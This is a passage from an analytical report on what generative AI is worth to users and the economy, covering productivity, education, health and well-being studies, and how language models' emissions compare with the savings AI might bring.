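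Estimates differ most for emotional use. A widely read survey of internet forums ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, while Deming points to the 1.9% in the table. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people were mainly expressing feelings, statements or reflections in about a fifth of recent conversations. These figures measure different things. Forum posts over-represent whatever people like to discuss, and topic labels miss feelings expressed in a question about medicine. Nearly all the expressive conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read also contained a request. Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 was nearly 50 million messages a day.

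A task's share of messages is a poor guide to its share of electricity use. In work conversations with Claude, building an app takes more than 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation. Tasks usually done by higher-paid workers tend to take more tokens, but the relationship is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet their tasks take about a twentieth of the tokens. A pharmacist's question about two medicines may matter a great deal to a patient but need only a short answer.

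All these studies can establish what people ask for, but not whether the answers helped. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. This is good evidence that people there have unmet needs, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT meets them.

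### What users say the tools are worth

Consumer surplus is what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, had developed the method to value other free digital services. The answers give a curve:

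probability of accepting = Λ(α + β × ln(offer))

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose α and β to fit the answers. The median is about $11, an amount half of users would accept. The mean, the area under the curve of refusals up to $500, is $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users; the average valuation fell slightly.

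The mean of $124.50 is the right figure for calculating a total, as it is for electricity, but it depends on very few people's answers. About 12% refused even $500, and they contribute at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. If the seven amounts were offered equally often, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 of them refused it.

The total also depends on where the offers are capped. The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.4, and for any β below 1 the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. On the same curve, a cap of $100 would give a mean of about $40, and a cap of $1,000 would give about $200. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, which is fair if the people who refused $500 would really have turned it down. But the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to go a month without the tools.

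Many users, though, place very little value on the tools. In an earlier survey that Collis presented, 44% of people who had adopted generative AI would have given it up for a month in exchange for $1.

Income was only weakly related to people's answers, so the worry that willingness to pay reflects wealth matters less here than in theory. Dependence is harder to dismiss, because a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot would demand a lot of money to give it up, and the survey counts that as benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out harms such as digital addiction and lost expertise. The $172 billion is a stated value, so it measures how much some people say they would miss the tools rather than how much the tools improve their lives.

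### Time saved at work

Experiments can measure what the tools do independently of people's opinions of them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Evaluators from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised the quality by 18%, and it helped the weaker writers most. This is strong evidence of an average effect on short, self-contained tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where a writer needs to know the customer and mistakes have consequences.

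Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best became slightly faster and slightly worse. In an earlier version (2023), they estimated a 34% gain for novices and suggested that the assistant was passing on the methods of the most able agents.

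In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that trials and natural experiments now cover legal analysis, software and education. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that most task-level estimates of the benefit lie between 15 and 50%.

A trial published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the best-known exception. Joel Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Surveys in which workers report their own time savings therefore deserve caution.

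Larger studies of whole jobs find smaller effects. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen staff among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their other work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official pay records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not changed noticeably by the end of 2024. The saved time may have made their work more pleasant or gone into more work, but it had not yet done much to meet their need for income.

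### Time saved at home

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for benefits in private life, using browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that choose ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so Blank and colleagues predicted adoption from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent more time on sites for tasks a chatbot could do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. Comparing households by predicted adoption removes much of the bias from other differences between them, provided that their 2021 browsing habits affected later browsing only through ChatGPT.

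Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold but did not change the time people spent on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for a job. People mostly opened ChatGPT during these productive tasks, and Blank and colleagues infer that the tasks became 76 to 176% more efficient.

The inference is indirect. Productive time didn't fall, so the extra leisure online must have come from offline activities or from other devices. Because the records leave out phones, a household that moved some viewing from a phone to a laptop would appear to have gained free time. Browsing records also don't show what anyone accomplished, so the efficiency figure comes from a model of how households would have divided a longer browsing day. Max-Neef counts leisure as a need, but an extra hour of video may not meet it as well as an hour's rest or a walk.

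### Tutoring and learning

A well-designed AI tutor can be very effective. Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4. Each half of the group used the tutor for a different topic. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of an hour. The teachers had carefully written the tutor's instructions and step-by-step solutions. The tests came right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much the students remembered at the end of the year.

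Two larger trials come closer to ordinary schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, reports a trial in Nigeria of six weeks of after-school sessions in which teachers guided pupils in using a chatbot. Pupils with a place in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Rose Wang and colleagues, describes a trial in which 900 human tutors taught 1,800 American pupils, and a random half of the tutors received suggestions from a model while teaching. Pupils whose tutors received suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the difference was 9 points among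 pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

The same technology can leave students worse off. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, one used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and one had only the textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hinting version raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the textbook group.

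Both versions would have looked like a great success to anyone who saw only the practice. The ordinary chatbot helped students finish the exercises, as they wanted, but interfered with the learning they needed from them. Education is meant to make students able to do something themselves, so an answer that does it for them can leave that need unmet.

Adults learning on the job face the same risk. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. Failing to learn the skill is less of a problem for people who never have to do the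 task alone, but someone still has to be able to check the code.

This evidence doesn't show how much the 10% of ChatGPT messages about tutoring and teaching help or harm. The trials compare particular designs, but people who use a general chatbot at home choose whether to ask for a hint or the answer.

### Health advice

Language models have passed medical examinations for years, but people can still struggle to get useful medical advice from them. In a study first published in 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was probably wrong and where to seek help. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a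 group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Participants left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the models gave.

Those models are now old. A newer one may ask better questions, which could close much of the gap. Higher scores on medical exams wouldn't be enough to show this, because the models in the trial already did well on their own.

Access to a language model hasn't automatically improved doctors' diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional references.

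The most encouraging evidence comes from 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a model running in the background reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and interrupted only when it found a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. The results are evidence of better care but not yet of better health, although even a real health benefit would be hard to detect from patients' reports because most minor illnesses pass whatever the clinician does.

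### Company, dependence and well-being

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, 43% of the conversations were role-play and 24% concerned mental health. When they treated it as an adviser, the leading topics were health and finance.

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, suggests that a carefully designed system can help. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the messages for safety, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are not getting the chatbot.

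Evidence on general chatbots is more troubling but harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to personal or impersonal conversations, but not how long they talked, so loneliness may have led people to talk for longer rather than resulted from it.

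*Brainrot* (2026) argues that studies of chatbot use too readily count growing personal use as a gain in welfare, without asking whether cheap replacements for human contact and services do harm. In Max-Neef's terms, the companion chatbot may be a pseudo-satisfier. The objection is a good one, but rising use alone proves neither harm nor benefit. A chatbot may be a loss for someone who would otherwise have called a friend, but better than nothing for someone who would have talked to nobody. To measure the effect, a trial would have to assign how much people use a chatbot and follow their friendships for months. Such measurements are scarce, since more than half of the well-being studies reviewed in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) are conceptual.

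### Why more activity is not always more value

Faster work benefits society only if it produces something useful. Software offers the clearest test, because programmers leave a record of every stage. They write lines of code, save groups of changes as "commits", submit them to colleagues for review, and eventually publish a release that other people can install.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool in turn: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

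| Stage | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of the new apps had hardly any users.

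They explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human work that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

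output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human work<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the human work hasn't changed. The equal weights are illustrative, but they show how a huge increase in one stage can add little to the last. The public benefits mainly from that last stage, while electricity use grows with the early ones.

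Releases aren't a perfect measure of value either. One release may contain more than it used to, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. The matching also can't rule out that developers adopted the tools just as they were about to get busier, though before adoption they had followed the same trend as the developers they were matched with.

Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to calculate that this would more than double a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa stresses that colleagues disagree with the calculation. A doubling of output would be an enormous gain, but measuring output by lines of code would give a figure four times as high.

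### Science and public services

Scientific papers raise the same problem as code. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analyzed two million preprints and found that researchers who appeared to have begun using language models posted 24 to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Among papers written with the models' help, more sophisticated language was associated with lower quality, the reverse of the usual pattern. Output rose most among researchers writing in a second language, which benefits them even if readers gain less.

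A few scientific results matter far more than the rest, so an average over papers misses much of science's value. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. Such a result has no market price, and its uses may take decades to appear. Hopes for climate research depend on similarly rare successes.

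Most of the evidence from public services measures only time saved. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Citizens benefit if they get correct answers to their claims sooner, but neither trial measured this. Error rates like those from the Nairobi clinics are closer to what a public service would need to know.

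### Forecasts for the whole economy

Forecasts of economic growth start from the task-level experiments and scale them up. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), uses a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI changes × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it will be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The experiments by Noy and Zhang and by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest an average labour saving of 27%. Labour is a little over half of costs, so the total cost of these tasks falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade.

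The assumption that using AI would pay in only 23% of the tasks it could affect came from research on the cost of computer vision, and of the formula's assumptions it has held up least well by 2026. If using AI paid in all of those tasks, the gain would be 2.9%. Agents have also widened the range of tasks AI could affect since 2024, and the formula leaves out gains from new products and faster research.

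Other forecasts are far higher. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in total. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without it, and calculated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points a year. Anthropic's January 2026 report lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks Claude fails. The estimate still relies on Claude's own estimates of the time saved and assumes that most of the economy adopts AI. It also extrapolates from single tasks to the whole economy, where bottlenecks like those in software could offset much of the gain.

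The forecasts for the next ten years therefore run from under 1% to about 16%. They don't all measure productivity the same way, but most of the gap comes from forecasters' assumptions about how many tasks AI will change and how much of the saving on each task will reach national productivity. Recent data favour the higher part of the range over Acemoglu's figure. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas, who had earlier found no gains from AI in American statistics, wrote in March 2026 that revised figures were beginning to show some. But many other things affect national productivity, including investment and the mix of jobs, and a few good quarters aren't enough to separate their effects from AI's.

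## Whether use of the models saves or adds emissions elsewhere

Higher productivity can lower emissions, if people do the same things with fewer resources, or raise them, if people do more. A language model has the same two possible effects on a smaller scale. It saves emissions only if it replaces something that would have emitted more, and only if people don't spend the time or money it frees on something more polluting. Economists call what would have happened without the model the counterfactual. The comparison has three terms:

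net change = emissions from the model − emissions from whatever it replaces + emissions from the use of freed time and money

Generating the tenant's letter emits just under 0.6 grams of CO2e on the average American grid. If the tenant would otherwise have driven a 10 km round trip to an advice office, the letter avoided about 2 kg, as much as generating more than 3,000 letters emits. If the tenant would have spent an extra half hour typing on a laptop, it avoided about 16 grams. It avoided no emissions if the tenant would have given up and written nothing. In all three cases, driving to the shops in the time saved would add another 2 kg. Nobody records which of these happened, so every published comparison has to rely on assumptions about them.

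### A page by a person and a page by a model

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assumed that people write 300 words an hour, reportedly Mark Twain's pace, so a 250-word page takes about 0.8 hours. They attributed the writer's whole carbon footprint during that time to the page. An American's footprint is about 15 tonnes of CO2e a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, which gave 1,400 grams for the page. The figure for a writer in India was 180 grams. They assigned 2.2 grams to a ChatGPT query, most of it a share of the emissions from training GPT-3, which they assumed OpenAI retrained every month.

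"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. The emissions it gives for text produce lower ratios. It reports a ratio of 1,100 between an American writer and ChatGPT, but its figures of 1,400 grams of CO2e for the writer's page and 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query give about 640. The higher ratio would be right if one query produced nearly two pages.

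The model's side of the comparison also leaves out the emissions of the person using it. Tomlinson and colleagues mention that an American's footprint during the minute spent typing the request is about 30 grams, far more than the query's. Including that minute cuts the ratio from 640 to about 43, and ten more minutes of checking and rewriting would cut it to between 4 and 5. They left revision out because people's own drafts need it too.

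Three of the four researchers returned to the question with Shaolei Ren in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024), which compared the energy, carbon, water and cost of a 500-word page written by a person and by a model. They chose assumptions less favourable to AI. For the person, they counted only household electricity, the emissions from generating it, and the water used at home or in generating it. They doubled the model's carbon and water to account for making the hardware. The table shows how many times more of each a person's page took than the model's.

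| | Llama 3 70B, US writer | Llama 3 70B, Indian writer | Gemma 2B, US writer | Gemma 2B, Indian writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 44 | 3.4 | 3,500 | 280 |
| Carbon | 53 | 13 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Water | 40 | 9.1 | 3,300 | 760 |
| Cost | 150 | 16 | 1,200 | 130 |

Both models are free to download, so the cost row compares OpenAI's prices at the time with minimum wages. Gemma 2B is small enough to run on a phone, and the comparison assumes that a page it writes is as good as a person's.

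The energy estimate for the larger model is high, which favors the person in the comparison. Ren and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 70B uses about 20 Wh to write a page, more than ten times the higher of the two per-prompt figures that Elsworth and colleagues quote for a Llama of that size. Lower energy figures for the model would raise all the ratios except the one for cost. The more serious problem is what the studies count as the person's share of the impact.

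### Whether a person's living footprint belongs in the sum

Ren and colleagues' energy ratio of 44 counts only the electricity an American uses at home. Counting all the energy an American uses, including fuel and electricity at work, would have raised the ratio to about 860. The ratio for the Indian writer is 3.4 because the average Indian household uses far less electricity, although the writing takes the same 1.67 hours in every case. This method attributes less energy to the same writing when the writer is poorer, and it would count a writer with no electricity as using less than any model. The ratios therefore reflect living standards more than ways of writing.

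Ren and colleagues defend the method by analogy with wages. An employer uses only part of a worker's time but pays a wage that supports the worker's whole life, so they argue that environmental accounts should also cover that whole life, not just the energy used in typing. This is a coherent way to divide a country's emissions among the things its people produce, but it doesn't show how emissions change when a model writes the page, because the writer still eats, heats a home and drives a car.

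The writer's footprint could shrink if the employer stopped paying for the work, but someone else would then have the money to spend. Ren and colleagues put an American writer's wages for a page at $12. The American economy emits roughly 0.2 kg of CO2e per dollar of output, so spending $12 elsewhere would emit about 2.4 kg. That is nearly as much as the 2.7 kg that Ren and colleagues assign to the writer when they include all of an American's emissions. Most of the writer's emissions would therefore be replaced by those of whoever spends the money instead. Any real reduction would come from making the writer poorer, which we can't count as a benefit when we are also assessing whether people's needs are met.

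The living footprint should not count when deciding whether to use a model. That leaves mainly the emissions from the writer's computer. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that a 75-watt laptop emits 27 grams while its owner writes a page, 12 times their estimate for a ChatGPT query. Generating the tenant's letter took as much electricity as the same laptop uses in just over a minute, so using the model saves energy if it shortens the job by two minutes and the tenant then closes the laptop. An agent's coding task uses 150 Wh, as much as the laptop uses in two hours. A programmer who saves an afternoon this way could use less electricity overall, but will almost certainly keep the machine on and start the next task.

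Woo (2025), by contrast, found that AI emitted 5 to 19 times as much as people did on programming problems. Woo must have counted far less for the people than their total emissions from living during that time. If a problem took an American an hour and Woo had counted that person's whole footprint for the hour, 1.7 kg, the AI would have had to use 25 to 90 kWh, as much as several hundred agent tasks. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM-assisted development emitted about 33 times as much as manual development.

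Software also makes it easier to judge people and models by the same standard. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a fair count includes every failed attempt. The writing studies count a page as finished whatever its quality. Newer models fail less often but may write many more tokens per attempt, so the ratios from 2025 are of little use for judging the agents of late 2026.

A rebound could also cancel the saving. People produce more pages when each one costs less, and many of the extra pages will not replace ones written by people. By Ren and colleagues' figures, an American firm that switched to Llama and wrote more than 44 times as many pages would use more energy than before.

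### Estimates of savings across the economy

Far larger savings could come from using AI to run power grids, factories and vehicles. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, although much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity.

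Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, citing the IEA, puts the possible reduction in emissions at around 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. This reduction is possible "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome." In the agency's survey of energy companies, the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Companies also can't optimise equipment that has no sensors or whose data they can't obtain, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

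*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035, from only three sectors. Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible low-carbon products would be in 2035, with and without AI, on a five-point scale. They used the growth of earlier technologies to convert these ratings into market shares. For power and transport, they also estimated how much more efficiently AI would let people use wind farms, solar panels and vehicles.

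| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes of CO2e | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | forecast supply and demand, and manage batteries and other small devices on the grid |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | find proteins for tastier and cheaper substitutes, and encourage people to buy them |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | match people to shared vehicles, find cheaper battery materials, and choose sites for chargers |

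The food estimate is the least secure because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI makes substitutes taste better and cost no more than meat and milk. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to take 8 to 14% of the market. In their most ambitious case, which makes this assumption, the share rises to 27 to 50%.

The power estimate uses an increase of up to 20% in the output of solar panels and wind turbines relative to their capacity. Better forecasts can reduce the electricity wasted because the grid can't take it, and can help operators run the turbines better. But they don't increase the available wind, and 20% looks high as a global average.

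Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft and PwC, and by Google and BCG, because companies that sell AI produced them and didn't disclose their full methods. Stern and colleagues' own data are not public either.

Even so, much smaller savings than these would outweigh the direct emissions from computing. The IEA projects emissions of about 350 million tonnes from all data centres in 2035, so roughly a tenth of Stern and colleagues' lower figure would be enough. They use a higher range for data centres, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and still find a net saving. But they leave out rebound effects and the use of AI in high-emission industries, so they are estimating what AI could do for the climate if people used it only for that purpose.

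### How much of the saving comes from language models

Neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues break down their totals by type of AI, so language models' share is unknown. It is probably small, judging by the applications they describe. The power sector accounts for between a third and a little over half of Stern and colleagues' total, and it mostly needs systems that predict weather, demand and equipment faults from measurements. Many of these systems are much smaller than a chatbot. The search for proteins and battery materials has also relied mainly on specialised models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

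Language models could also help reduce emissions by writing software for a grid operator, searching the research literature, or persuading someone to try a meat substitute. These contributions may grow as agents improve, but no one has published an estimate of their size.

A company that weighs all of these savings against the electricity its chatbots use is therefore crediting chatbots with savings from another kind of AI. It is reasonable to compare the savings only with the electricity used by AI as a whole, and the comparison must also include the uses of AI that raise emissions.

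### AI in fossil fuel production

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, plan wells and predict equipment failures. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* cites a consultancy's report that AI can cut the time to process a three-dimensional survey from a year to about two weeks. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could lower the cost of drilling new American wells by about 30% and make another 10 to 30 billion barrels recoverable.

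Will and Holly Alpine, former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the issue, published a study of AI's effect on emissions in August 2026. They used a model of the world economy in which a change in one industry's costs alters prices and demand in the others. They converted evidence about AI into productivity gains for fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, adjusted the model to match the IEA's projections for 2035, and varied how widely each industry adopted AI. In their 64 scenarios, net emissions fell only where AI did not significantly improve fossil fuel companies' productivity. They estimated the net increase at 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, Greenberg reports in *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought*.

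That range already subtracts the benefit of AI in renewable energy. Fossil fuel companies' productivity gains alone added 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes, according to *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, so AI in renewables offset only about a quarter of that. The Alpines calculate that renewable energy companies would need a productivity gain four to five times as large as the fossil fuel companies' to cancel the increase.

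One likely reason for the imbalance is that cheaper clean energy partly replaces other clean energy. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes a test in which John Sterman of the MIT Sloan School of Management halved the cost of new nuclear plants in a climate simulator. In the simulation, nuclear power grew much faster, but it displaced renewables as well as coal and gas, and the climate benefit was negligible. Cheaper oil, by contrast, encourages people to burn more of it.

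The upper end of the Alpines' range is hard to accept. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so if the whole 1.8 billion tonnes came from oil, the world would have to burn more than 11 million extra barrels a day, over a tenth of current consumption. The lower end is more plausible, at 3 million extra barrels a day. Extra coal or gas could account for part of either figure. Less of the newly accessible oil will reach the market if producers such as Saudi Arabia cut output to support the price, or if more people drive electric cars. But the range covers only CO2, so methane leaks from additional wells would increase the harm.

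These emissions can't simply be subtracted from Stern and colleagues' savings, because both studies count the benefits to renewable energy. Their estimates of those benefits also differ. Stern and colleagues expect better use of wind and solar power alone to save 1.8 billion tonnes a year, whereas the difference between the Alpines' gross and net figures implies that AI in renewables saves no more than about 0.6 billion. Most of the AI behind both the emissions and the savings is not a language model, so it is a mistake to blame chatbot users for emissions from better seismic analysis or to credit a chatbot with the output of a wind farm.

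### Rebound outside computing

Language models are partly responsible for the effects of faster economic growth. Outside data centres, a rebound occurs when people and firms use the time and money that AI saves to make, buy and travel more. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on long-term climate targets*, a submitted manuscript, observes that people generally use gains from digital technology to save time rather than energy. Sterman makes a similar point about electric cars, which can save their owners thousands of dollars a year. Executives asked how they would spend that money often suggest a family trip to Disney World, which can produce more emissions than the car avoids.

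The IEA estimates that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%, and that AI applications could save about 3%, so the net effect could be a rise or a fall. The growth may be more likely than the savings, because it requires only ordinary commercial adoption, while the savings depend on removing specific barriers.

A study of the American economy finds a far smaller effect, with AI adoption adding about 896,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.02% of national emissions, according to IOP Publishing. The estimates probably differ because they assume different amounts of growth from AI, which is as uncertain here as in the productivity forecasts.

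### The carbon debt

Even if AI eventually saves more emissions than it adds, the savings can come too late to prevent harm. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk argue that AI raises emissions today, while the reductions it makes possible will take years. They call the extra emissions that build up in the meantime a carbon debt.

Sterman and Turliuk write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality." Suppose an AI system emits one tonne of CO2 a year, and from the sixth year it saves two tonnes a year elsewhere. Its cumulative net emissions reach five tonnes after five years, then fall by one tonne a year, reaching zero after ten. But the extra CO2 has warmed the planet for a decade, and ice that melted and forests that burned in that time don't return.

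The delays in this argument occur mostly outside the laboratory. A new battery material needs pilot plants, investors, permits, factories and supply chains before it can cut emissions on a large scale. Better control software can cut them sooner. Google says its DeepMind system cut the energy used for cooling its data centres by 40%. The argument is therefore stronger for inventions than for improvements to existing equipment.

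Sterman and colleagues built part of the argument into En-ROADS, an online climate simulator. Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS* explains that the simulator calculates data centres' emissions by multiplying five quantities:

emissions = population × output per person × computing per unit of output × electricity per unit of computing × carbon intensity

In the simulator, as people use more computing, developers find more uses for it, which raises demand further. Experience also makes computing cheaper and more efficient, and lower costs lead to more use. With these effects, the default settings produce a rise in data centres' emissions from about 0.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026 to 1.25 billion in 2100. The 2026 figure looks too high, since the simulator assumes 810 TWh of electricity use that year, two-thirds more than the IEA's total for 2025.

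MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that these direct emissions would add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100, which also seems high. Even if data centres emitted 1.25 billion tonnes of CO2 every year until 2100, the total would be about 93 billion tonnes. At climate scientists' central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that would add about 0.04°C. The published figure may come from a scenario with faster growth. Either way, the direct effect is small, and cutting the energy needed for computing to a quarter makes almost no difference to the projected warming.

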